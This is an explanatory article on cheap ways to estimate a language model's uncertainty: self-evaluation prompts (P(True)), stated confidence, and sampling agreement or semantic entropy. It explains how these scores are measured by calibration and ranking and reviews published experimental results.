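# Asking a language model how sure it is: self-evaluation prompts and stated confidence as cheap uncertainty estimates

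## Uncertainty estimates and how they are scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. An uncertainty estimate is a score meant to show how likely an answer is to be wrong. The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model. A user, or a program acting for the user, can ask a follow-up question about the answer or request a confidence figure along with it. The main alternative is to ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers agree.

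*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) lists three uses for such a score: a system can decline to answer, warn the user that an answer is unreliable, or look for supporting documents first. The threshold for taking such a step depends on how much mistakes cost. If a wrong answer costs a company ten times as much as passing the question to a member of staff, the system should show an answer only when its chance of being wrong is below one in ten. The company then needs a score that gives accurate probabilities. If staff simply have time to check a fifth of all answers, the score only needs to rank the worst fifth at the bottom.

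Models often answer questions when they would do better to abstain. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% on a test of factual knowledge for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, so admitting ignorance lowers it. It varies widely among leading models. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, which implies about 5 wrong answers and 37 abstentions per hundred questions. A model that guesses far more often than Carbon can still have some internal sign that it is guessing, even though it answers anyway. Uncertainty estimates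 are attempts to detect that sign from outside the model.

### Three ways to get a score

Take the question "What is the capital of France?" and suppose that a model has answered "Paris".

One option is a self-evaluation prompt, a second message that repeats the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. A language model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the score is the probability it assigns to the token "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) named this score P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Farquhar and colleagues used a version that labels the choices "a" and "b" and takes the probability of "a" as the score.

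The probability the model has already assigned to the word "Paris" reflects both its confidence in the answer and its choice of phrasing. Even when the model is confident that the city is Paris, the probability may be split among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Kadavath and colleagues raise the same problem for multiple-choice questions, where they would not expect calibrated probabilities unless the prompt lists the options first. A true-or-false question avoids this problem because there are only two replies, and every phrasing of the right answer leads to the same one.

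The next option is stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. The prompt asks for a number from 0 to 100, or for a phrase such as "very likely", and the score is whatever the model writes. The model can give its confidence along with the answer (one-stage) or when asked in a second turn (two-stage). It generates "90%" by the same process as an answer such as "Paris". That process doesn't guarantee that the number matches the probability the model puts on its answer, or the chance that the answer is right, so any match has to be tested by experiment.

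Repeated sampling skips the question about confidence altogether. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can bring different answers on different runs. Draw $K$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and call the commonest one $\hat{a}$. Sampling agreement, which papers usually call self-consistency, is the share of answers that match it. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write it as

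$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat{a}],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

It is easy to tell whether two answers match when they are multiple-choice letters or numbers, but harder when they are free text. Suppose ten runs produce "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once. Under exact matching, agreement is only 0.5, although nine of the ten answers name the same city.

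Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by grouping answers according to meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps. First the method samples a set of answers. Then it compares them in pairs and puts two answers in one group if each follows logically from the other, given the question. Last, it adds up the probabilities of the answers within each group $c$ and computes the entropy over groups:

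$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the question and $s$ is an answer. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one meaning, and it rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. Kuhn and colleagues work through the Paris case with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. It drops to 0.33 after "Paris" and "It's Paris" are merged into one group with probability 0.9. If the second answer had been "Rome", there would have been nothing to merge, and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94.

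Agreement looks only at the largest group, while entropy takes in the rest as well. Six answers of "Paris" and four of "London" give an agreement of 0.6, and so do six of "Paris" and four different wrong cities. The semantic entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second. (Entropy also runs the other way from a confidence: a high value is a bad sign, so one flips it before comparing it with the other scores.)

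Grouping answers by meaning requires judging whether they are equivalent, and those judgments are sometimes wrong. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another. They labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the model judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues, who preferred the larger GPT-3.5 as judge, give an example of a grouping error. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and so wrongly flagged a good answer.

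Even with a perfect judge, repeated sampling can only detect errors that vary from run to run, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For example, a model asked about a drug may sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. If a model has absorbed a common misconception and repeats it every time, its answers agree perfectly and semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claims to confabulations.

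### What access each method needs

P(True) requires the probability the model assigns to the token "True". Many commercial services hide token probabilities, though this can change. GPT-4's were unavailable when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments but available by the time their paper appeared. Without these probabilities, a self-evaluation prompt yields only a written "True" or "False", which is too coarse to rank answers by confidence.

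Stated confidence works with any service that returns text. Sampling agreement does too, if the service allows repeated calls with some randomness, but each call costs about as much as the first answer. The original form of semantic entropy needs token probabilities for whole answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added a discrete version that uses each group's share of the samples as its probability, so a group with nine of ten samples gets 0.9. In their tests, it performed about as well as the full version.

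The kind of model matters as much as the kind of access. A base model has learned only to predict text, from a very large body of writing. That training pushes its token probabilities towards the frequencies with which words really follow one another, and this gives some reason to expect sensible probabilities from it. But a base model is awkward to use, since it may carry on from a question by writing more questions. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of requests with good replies, and the result is an instruction-tuned model. Usually they add another stage. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the main model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. (The usual name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.)

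None of this later training aims at accurate probabilities. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that tuning on human feedback can make a model's stated confidence less reliable and too high. Kadavath and colleagues ran almost all their tests on base models, so their results may not carry over to the assistants that the public uses, which have had this later training.

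### Four measures of a good score

To test an uncertainty estimate, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and compare the marks with the confidence scores. Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the $n$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size $n_m$:

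$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_m-\mathrm{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged.

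The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$, and lower is better. It depends on both calibration and discrimination. A model that always states 50% confidence scores exactly 0.25, which Kadavath and colleagues give as chance level.

The accuracy-coverage curve is closest to what a user would notice. It shows how accurate the remaining answers are when only the most confident 90%, 80%, 70% and so on are kept. If the confidence score is informative, accuracy rises as coverage, the share of answers kept, falls. Farquhar and colleagues call the points on this curve rejection accuracy and summarize the curve by the area under it. That area depends more than AUROC does on the model's accuracy on the full set of answers, so it is a poor way to compare confidence scores across models that differ in accuracy.

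A small example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right, and three scorers rate its answers. Scorer A gives every answer 90%, scorer B gives every answer 70%, and scorer C gives each right answer 80% and each wrong answer 60%.

| Scorer | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
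| A | 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| C | 80% | 60% | 0.32 | 1 | 0.136 |

For A, all ten answers fall in one group, where confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is 0.20. B's confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE is zero. C has two groups. In the first, seven answers have confidence 0.80 and all are right, a gap of 0.20. In the second, three answers have confidence 0.60 and none is right, a gap of 0.60. Weighting the gaps by group size gives an ECE of $0.7 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.32$, the worst in the table.

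Yet C is the only useful scorer of the three. It ranks the right answer above the wrong one in all 21 possible pairs, while A and B tie on every pair. A system that shows only answers C scores above 70% would show the seven right ones and withhold the three wrong ones. With A or B, any cut-off would show every answer or none, and dropping answers at random would leave accuracy at about 70% whatever the coverage. Lin and colleagues point out that a scorer like B, which always reports the average accuracy, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

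Good calibration and useful ranking are different properties, and poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. C's numbers are off, but anyone with a set of marked answers could learn that "80%" from C means right and "60%" means wrong, and relabel them. Relabelling would also turn A into B, but it could not turn B into C, because B gives every answer the same number.

The Brier score ranks the three sensibly here. Lin and colleagues explain that it adds a penalty for poor calibration to a fixed amount that depends only on overall accuracy, then subtracts a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones. With seven right out of ten, the fixed amount is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, which is B's score. A has a calibration penalty of 0.04, which brings its score to 0.25. C has a larger penalty, 0.136, but its credit of 0.21 cancels the fixed amount, so its score is 0.136. However, a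 reader can't tell from a Brier score alone which part went wrong.

Del and colleagues chose AUROC for reasons like these. Models often state their confidence on the wrong scale, and agreement among $K$ samples can only change in steps of $1/K$, so ECE and the Brier score would partly measure the scale. AUROC is a fair choice if the aim is to rank answers for checking, but the company with the one-in-ten rule would still need to know about calibration.

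Another problem with ECE is that papers compute it in different ways. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with an equal number of predictions in each. Others divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, so the number of predictions in each group can vary. Some papers average the absolute gaps, as in the formula above. Others take the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. Kadavath and colleagues also report this squared version, which they consider better founded in theory though less common.

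These choices can change how scorers compare. Scorer C's ECE of 0.32 came from intervals narrow enough to separate the 60% answers from the 80% ones. With two groups of five answers each, it falls to 0.24. With just two intervals, below and above 50%, all ten answers land in one group, where average confidence is 74% and accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is 0.04. The squared version with narrow intervals gives 0.37. A's score is 0.20 in every case, so whether C counts as better or worse calibrated than A depends on the grouping. Lin and colleagues report that the number and type of groups can also change the ranking of methods in real comparisons. ECEs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers formed their groups and averaged their gaps in the same way.

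## Anthropic's 2022 experiment on asking whether an answer is true

P(True) comes from experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether language models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They used four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

When a multiple-choice question listed its options by letter, the largest models gave the letters well-calibrated probabilities. But a model can do that by comparing the options with one another, without judging whether any of them is correct. The researchers therefore replaced the last option with "none of the above", and both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

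Asking about one answer at a time worked better. For each question, the researchers took the correct option and a random wrong one and asked the models whether each was true or false. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on this test, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. The researchers then asked the same question about answers the models had written themselves.

### From two letters to a probability

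The model first answers a question at temperature 1, which means it picks each token in proportion to its probability. A new prompt then repeats the question, presents the reply as a "proposed answer", and offers two options, (A) for true and (B) for false. The prompt ends where the letter should come, so a program can read the probabilities of the two letters directly, without the model writing anything.

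Some probability always goes to other tokens, so later work often rescales the two numbers to add up to one. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compute

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A})+p(\text{B})}.$$

If "A" has probability 0.60 and "B" has 0.20, the score is 0.75.

Other researchers use the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" instead of the letters. A model's vocabulary usually contains several versions of each word, with and without a capital or a leading space. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up their probabilities, while *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses only the highest-scoring version of each word. The multilingual study also keeps the English words when the rest of the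 prompt is in another language. In French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, most of the models it covers split at least one of the two translated words into several tokens, so the first token's probability would cover only the beginning of the word.

If a model starts its reply with something other than a verdict, the first token gives no usable score. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) handles this by searching the rest of the reply for where "true" or "false" appears.

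### Results on the models' own answers

Kadavath and colleagues used five tasks. Three require short answers: answering quiz questions (TriviaQA), solving arithmetic problems, and supplying the missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA). The other two require longer answers: solving school mathematics problems with written working (GSM8k) and writing short Python programs (HumanEval).

The researchers started with a general prompt containing six worked examples that they wrote by hand and did not tune. They call this version "zero-shot" because none of the examples come from the task being tested. With this prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model's scores visibly separated right answers from wrong ones, but they were poor probabilities. Scores were typically close to 50%, and on arithmetic almost every answer scored above 50%, whether it was right or wrong. Scorer C in the earlier example had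 the same problem.

Showing the model twenty examples from the same task, each with the correct verdict, largely corrected the calibration but improved AUROC less. This is roughly what one would expect, since the examples show how often answers of this kind are right, which helps to set the scale of the scores. The researchers took the examples from the test sets themselves, so a user who wanted the same benefit would need marked answers to questions much like their own.

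Ranking also improved when the researchers drew five answers to the same question, listed them all in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asked whether a particular one was true. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the prompt asks about Monroe. The list gives the model some of the information that sampling agreement would measure, which here counts against Monroe because Jefferson appears more often.

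Performance improved a good deal on all three short-answer tasks, but less on mathematics problems and programs. A side experiment suggests a reason. Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 answers to each question and measured how much they varied. On programs, this variation predicted errors less well for larger models, because they often wrote many different correct programs. When correct answers vary that much, four other answers probably provide little information about whether the fifth is correct.

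Using twenty examples and five samples together gave the best Brier score on every task. But Brier scores are a poor way to compare models of different sizes here. The small models got nearly all the programs and mathematics problems wrong, so a P(True) near zero for everything gave them a very good score.

As a more practical measure, the researchers checked accuracy on only the answers with P(True) above 0.5. These were right far more often than the models' answers overall, and the gap widened with model size. Kadavath and colleagues conclude that as models grow, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them. However, the measure ignores coverage, so a model could score well by accepting very few answers and rejecting many correct ones.

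### Why a model's own answers are hard to judge

P(True) was less accurate on the models' own answers than on options that people had written. One likely reason is that a model writes a wrong answer only if it gives that answer a fair probability, so its mistakes tend to be ones it rates as plausible, whereas a random wrong option may be absurd, such as Michael Jackson as the first president. Kadavath and colleagues describe the model's mistakes as lying close to its own boundary between valid and invalid answers.

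The researchers found support for this when they had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them. Larger models were also better judges, even of their own answers.

Kadavath and colleagues add that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own text from text that someone else supplied, so it can't correct for its own habits. Self-evaluation should therefore be weakest on errors that the model has learned thoroughly. If a model has learned a popular misconception in training, that training will also tend to make it favour "True" when it evaluates an answer containing the misconception.

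### Three procedures under one name

Researchers now use the name P(True) for three procedures that differ greatly in cost.

| Version | What the prompt adds to the question and answer | Extra calls per answer | Needs marked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Nothing | 1 | No |
| With worked examples | 6 to 20 other questions and answers, each with a verdict | 1, with a longer prompt | Yes |
| With sampled answers | The model's other answers to the same question, usually with worked examples too | 5 to 11 | Usually |

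Only the bare version requires little in every respect. It's also the easiest to add for someone using a commercial model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) makes a second call of this kind to Claude Sonnet 5. Kadavath and colleagues did not test the bare version on the models' own answers, since even their "zero-shot" prompt contained six worked examples.

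The best-known comparison of P(True) with semantic entropy used the version of P(True) that needs the most computation. For each question, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers, listed them all in the prompt, and added up to twenty marked examples from the same set of questions. Over 30 combinations of model and task, this P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, against 0.790 for semantic entropy. P(True) used the same ten samples as well as the marked examples, so semantic entropy made better use of the samples. The comparison doesn't show how well P(True) would have done with a single call and no samples or examples in the prompt. The model would have had less information, but also a much shorter and simpler prompt.

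Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of prompt in *Semantic Entropy Probes* and group P(True) with the methods that need ten additional answers. They report that P(True)'s performance usually stayed the same when the worked examples came from a different task. This fits the 2022 finding that examples mainly improve calibration, because they measured performance with AUROC, which does not measure calibration.

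Farquhar and colleagues came closer to the bare version in a separate test. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, checked 150 of its claims by hand and found 45 to be false. One baseline asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, yes or no. Another listed regenerated answers, asked the question ten times and used the share of "yes" replies, because GPT-4's token probabilities were hidden at the time. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either, although the single question gave only a yes or no rather than a graded score.

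The version of P(True) that takes more computation also varies a great deal from model to model. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) followed Farquhar and colleagues' procedure with three instruction-tuned models and four sets of questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.414 to 0.843. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, it was below 0.5 on all four sets, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The highest AUROC was for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on simple mathematics problems. Ciosek and colleagues also scored each answer by its own likelihood, which takes no extra calls. P(True) did better than this likelihood score in only three of the twelve combinations of model and question set.

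### Predicting whether the model knows

Kadavath and colleagues also tried to estimate, before the model answers a question, the probability that it will answer correctly. They called this P(IK), short for "I know". Unlike P(True), it requires training. They added an extra output that produces a number at the last token of the question. They then sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and graded them. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They trained the whole model, including the new output, on these labels.

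The 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions, with an AUROC of 0.864. The researchers then tested this model on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on every task except GSM8k.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on all tasks but GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
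| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |

Training on quiz questions transferred weakly to tasks other than arithmetic. Arithmetic may be a special case because its problems range from one-digit to five-digit sums, and the length of the numbers alone shows roughly how hard a problem is. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for every question, and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get.

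P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant information. When asked which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18%. When the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although they had trained it only on questions without added context.

It is less clear whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, the researchers trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and compared their P(IK) on quiz questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) averaged 46% to 48% on the questions that only it could answer and about 41% on those that only the other could, a small difference in the expected direction.

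Farquhar and colleagues tested a simpler variant of P(IK), which leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small classifier on its internal state. Its average AUROC was 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions. P(IK) takes almost no compute to run, but somebody has to collect marked answers first, ideally for the same kind of question. Kadavath and colleagues also considered having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and left the idea for later.

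### A temperature fix for a preference-trained model

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick check on models that Anthropic had trained further on human preferences, and these models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. The researchers were not surprised, because this kind of training concentrates a model's probabilities on the replies that earn the most reward.

A simple correction largely fixed the problem: they raised the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities. With two options and an original probability $p$, the corrected value at temperature $T$ is

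$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 2.5$, a probability of 99% becomes 86%, 90% becomes 71%, and 50% stays at 50%. The same temperature worked on three sets of questions. The correction can fix the scale of two-option scores, but it doesn't change their ranking. Kadavath and colleagues did not try it on P(True) for the models' own answers, and they warn that heavier training might distort probabilities in ways that no single temperature can correct.

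### Self-verification against plain answer likelihood

An extra call to the model is worth making only if it gives a better uncertainty estimate than the token probabilities already produced with the answer. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that these probabilities help separate right answers from wrong ones. In May 2026, Phalod tested the bare version of P(True) directly against token probabilities.

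Phalod tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which has hard science questions, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions. For each question, a program computed the average log-probability per token of each option's text and chose the option with the highest average as the model's answer. Phalod then asked the same model whether that answer was correct and used P(True) as the "self-verification" score.

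The table compares the AUROC of the self-evaluation score with that of two baselines that need no extra prompt. Both baselines convert the options' log-probabilities into shares that add up to one and use the winning option's share as the score. One uses the average log-probability per token, and the other uses the total.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: total | ARC: self-verification | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: total | TruthfulQA: self-verification |
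|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On the science questions, self-verification ranked answers best for Phi-2 and both Qwen models, with large gains. On TruthfulQA, the total log-probability did better than self-verification for all five models. For TinyLlama, self-verification was worse than chance. This pattern is consistent with self-evaluation failing on well-learned misconceptions, though Phalod cautions that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

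When self-verification works, it can considerably reduce the number of wrong answers a user sees. If Qwen-7B answered only the half of the science questions with the highest self-verification scores, 12% of its answers would be wrong, compared with 15% using total log-probability and 36% using average log-probability. But if the model skipped only the least confident fifth of the questions, total log-probability would do better, with 24% of answers wrong against 27% for self-verification. Part of that advantage may come from better answers, because Phalod graded the total log-probability method on the options with the highest totals.

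Qwen-7B's self-verification had the highest AUROC in the whole test, but it was less well calibrated than the average log-probability, with an ECE of 0.239 against 0.166 on the same questions. Changing the prompt's opening sentence to present the task as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620, but made little difference on the science questions.

The way the models chose their answers probably makes self-verification look more effective than it is. Qwen-7B got only 60% of the science questions right under the averaging rule, and some of its errors may come from the rule rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. The rule can select an option because its wording is predictable, even if the model would never have chosen it when asked outright. The model can easily reject such an error when asked to check it, unlike the plausible mistakes that Kadavath and colleagues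 had in mind. All five models are also small and far behind current ones.

In September 2026, Kapikiran and colleagues had models write their answers freely, used another model to mark them, and compared a single P(True) call with the likelihood of the answer. They give detailed results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the small Ministral-3-3B on TruthfulQA and two sets of academic and medical questions. P(True) had a higher AUROC than the total log-probability in all six combinations of model and dataset, and higher than the average log-probability per token in four. The two exceptions were on the medical questions. The comparison isn't exact, because the likelihood scores applied to the best-scoring of up to four sampled answers, while P(True) applied to a single answer.

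The largest gap was for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, where P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.71 while the two likelihood scores were 0.48 and 0.53. Phalod had found that total log-probability did better on TruthfulQA for every model. The difference in format may explain much of this. With fixed options, a program compares the likelihoods of a few given texts, and these are informative. In free text, likelihood also depends on how the answer is phrased, which doesn't matter to a true-or-false question. The extra call for P(True) is therefore easier to justify for written answers than for multiple choice, although the AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.71 that Kapikiran and colleagues found for it mean that many wrong answers still rank above right ones.

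## The 2023 experiment on asking for a number

Kadavath and colleagues left stated confidence for later work. In the same year, in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI base model, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions.

### Training GPT-3 on its own success rates

The researchers wrote 21 kinds of arithmetic task and divided each by the number of digits and the number format. For training, they drew 100 questions from each subdivision of the addition and subtraction tasks, recorded GPT-3's answers, and used the share it got right as the confidence label for every answer in that subdivision. If GPT-3 got 44% of a certain kind of subtraction right, they labeled all 100 answers "44%", including the wrong ones.

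These labels describe how hard a type of question is for GPT-3, so the experiment is closer to P(IK) than to P(True). Lin, Hilton and Evans acknowledge that the labels can be wrong. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because GPT-3 fails most multiplications of two-digit numbers.

They tested the trained model on two new sets of questions. The first covered multiplication and division, and the second had questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3 did much better on the second set, with a median accuracy of 65% against 21% on the training questions, so a model that kept the confidence levels typical of its training would be far too cautious. The table gives Brier scores.

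| Source of the confidence score | Questions with many right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same confidence every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The stated number did best by a wide margin on the first set, though it was still too low. On the second set, it did no better than a constant and worse than both scores based on token probabilities. What GPT-3 learned from training on sums therefore carried over to new questions, but not reliably.

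Expressing confidence in words worked about as well as using numbers. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" did very slightly better as confidence levels than a scale from "lowest" to "highest", so the model must have learned what the labels meant from the training data. Putting fifty labelled examples in the prompt, without training the model, gave almost the same calibration as training it. For that test, the researchers averaged the five likeliest confidence tokens, weighted by probability, which isn't possible with a service that returns only text. They take the fifty-example result as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had information about its own accuracy before they trained it.

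### Ways of asking a chat model

If fifty examples were enough for a base model, a model that already follows instructions might need none. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the chat version of Llama 2 in *Just Ask for Calibration*. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study at about the same time, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. The last two rows of the table are theirs.

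| Way of asking | What the prompts request | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| One-stage number | A best guess and the probability that it is correct | 1 |
| Several guesses | Two or four guesses with a probability for each; the likeliest becomes the answer | 1 |
| Two-stage number | A guess alone, then its probability in a second turn | 2 |
| Two-stage after reasoning | A step-by-step explanation and a guess, then the probability | 2 |
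| Phrase | A guess and a phrase from a fixed list, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance" | 1 |
| Check in a new chat | A judgment, with reasons, of how likely a "possible answer" is to be correct | 2 |
| Confidence by step | A confidence for each step of the working | 1 |

When the model gives its confidence in each step, the overall score is the product of those figures. Six steps at 95% each give 74%, so a longer solution gets a lower score even if the model is equally confident in each step. Most of these prompts are still in use. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes the one-stage number and several guesses, and asks for figures with two decimal places.

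A phrase such as "Likely" has to be converted into a number before anyone can score it. Tian and colleagues did this in two ways. The first used a survey in which 123 people on social media gave the probability that each phrase suggested to them. The second used how often the model's answers with that phrase were right, regardless of the phrase's ordinary meaning. If 60% of the answers that GPT-3.5 called "Likely" were right, "Likely" became 60%.

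Later models assign somewhat different probabilities to these words than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven expressions. The models ranked the expressions as people do but gave most of them higher probabilities. The widest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% in human studies. The researchers also had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. Most models returned a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

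### Results for GPT-3.5

Tian and colleagues used 1,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The models answered in free text, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference. The table shows ECE for GPT-3.5.

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency over ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
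| "Is True" | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One-stage number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One-stage, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Two-stage number | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Two-stage after reasoning | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Phrase, numbers from the survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, numbers from marked answers | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

On TriviaQA the one-stage number halved the ECE of the ten-sample baseline. On SciQ the improvement was small until the prompt asked for four guesses. On TruthfulQA no method that did without marked answers got below 0.2. Asking for the probability in a second turn made calibration worse than asking for it with the answer, and written reasoning made little difference. (A change of wording alone seems to matter less: in *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave closely correlated figures under two phrasings of the request.)

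The paper describes its result as stated confidence outperforming the model's own "conditional probabilities". The researchers could not read those probabilities from the commercial models, so they estimated them by drawing ten answers, merging those with the same meaning, and taking the share of the most common one. This method is sampling agreement. They also estimated the "Is True" score by repeated sampling. The experiment was therefore an early comparison of one call with ten, and the single call gave better-calibrated confidence.

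The ranking results were much closer. The AUC the paper reports is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, not AUROC. GPT-3.5's one-stage number had an area of 0.879 on TriviaQA, against 0.869 for ten samples, and 0.744 on SciQ, against 0.752. On TriviaQA, the number had a lower ECE than sampling for all five models, but sampling had the larger area for GPT-4, Claude 1 and Llama 2. Claude 1 had the widest gap in area, with 0.915 for sampling and 0.839 for the number.

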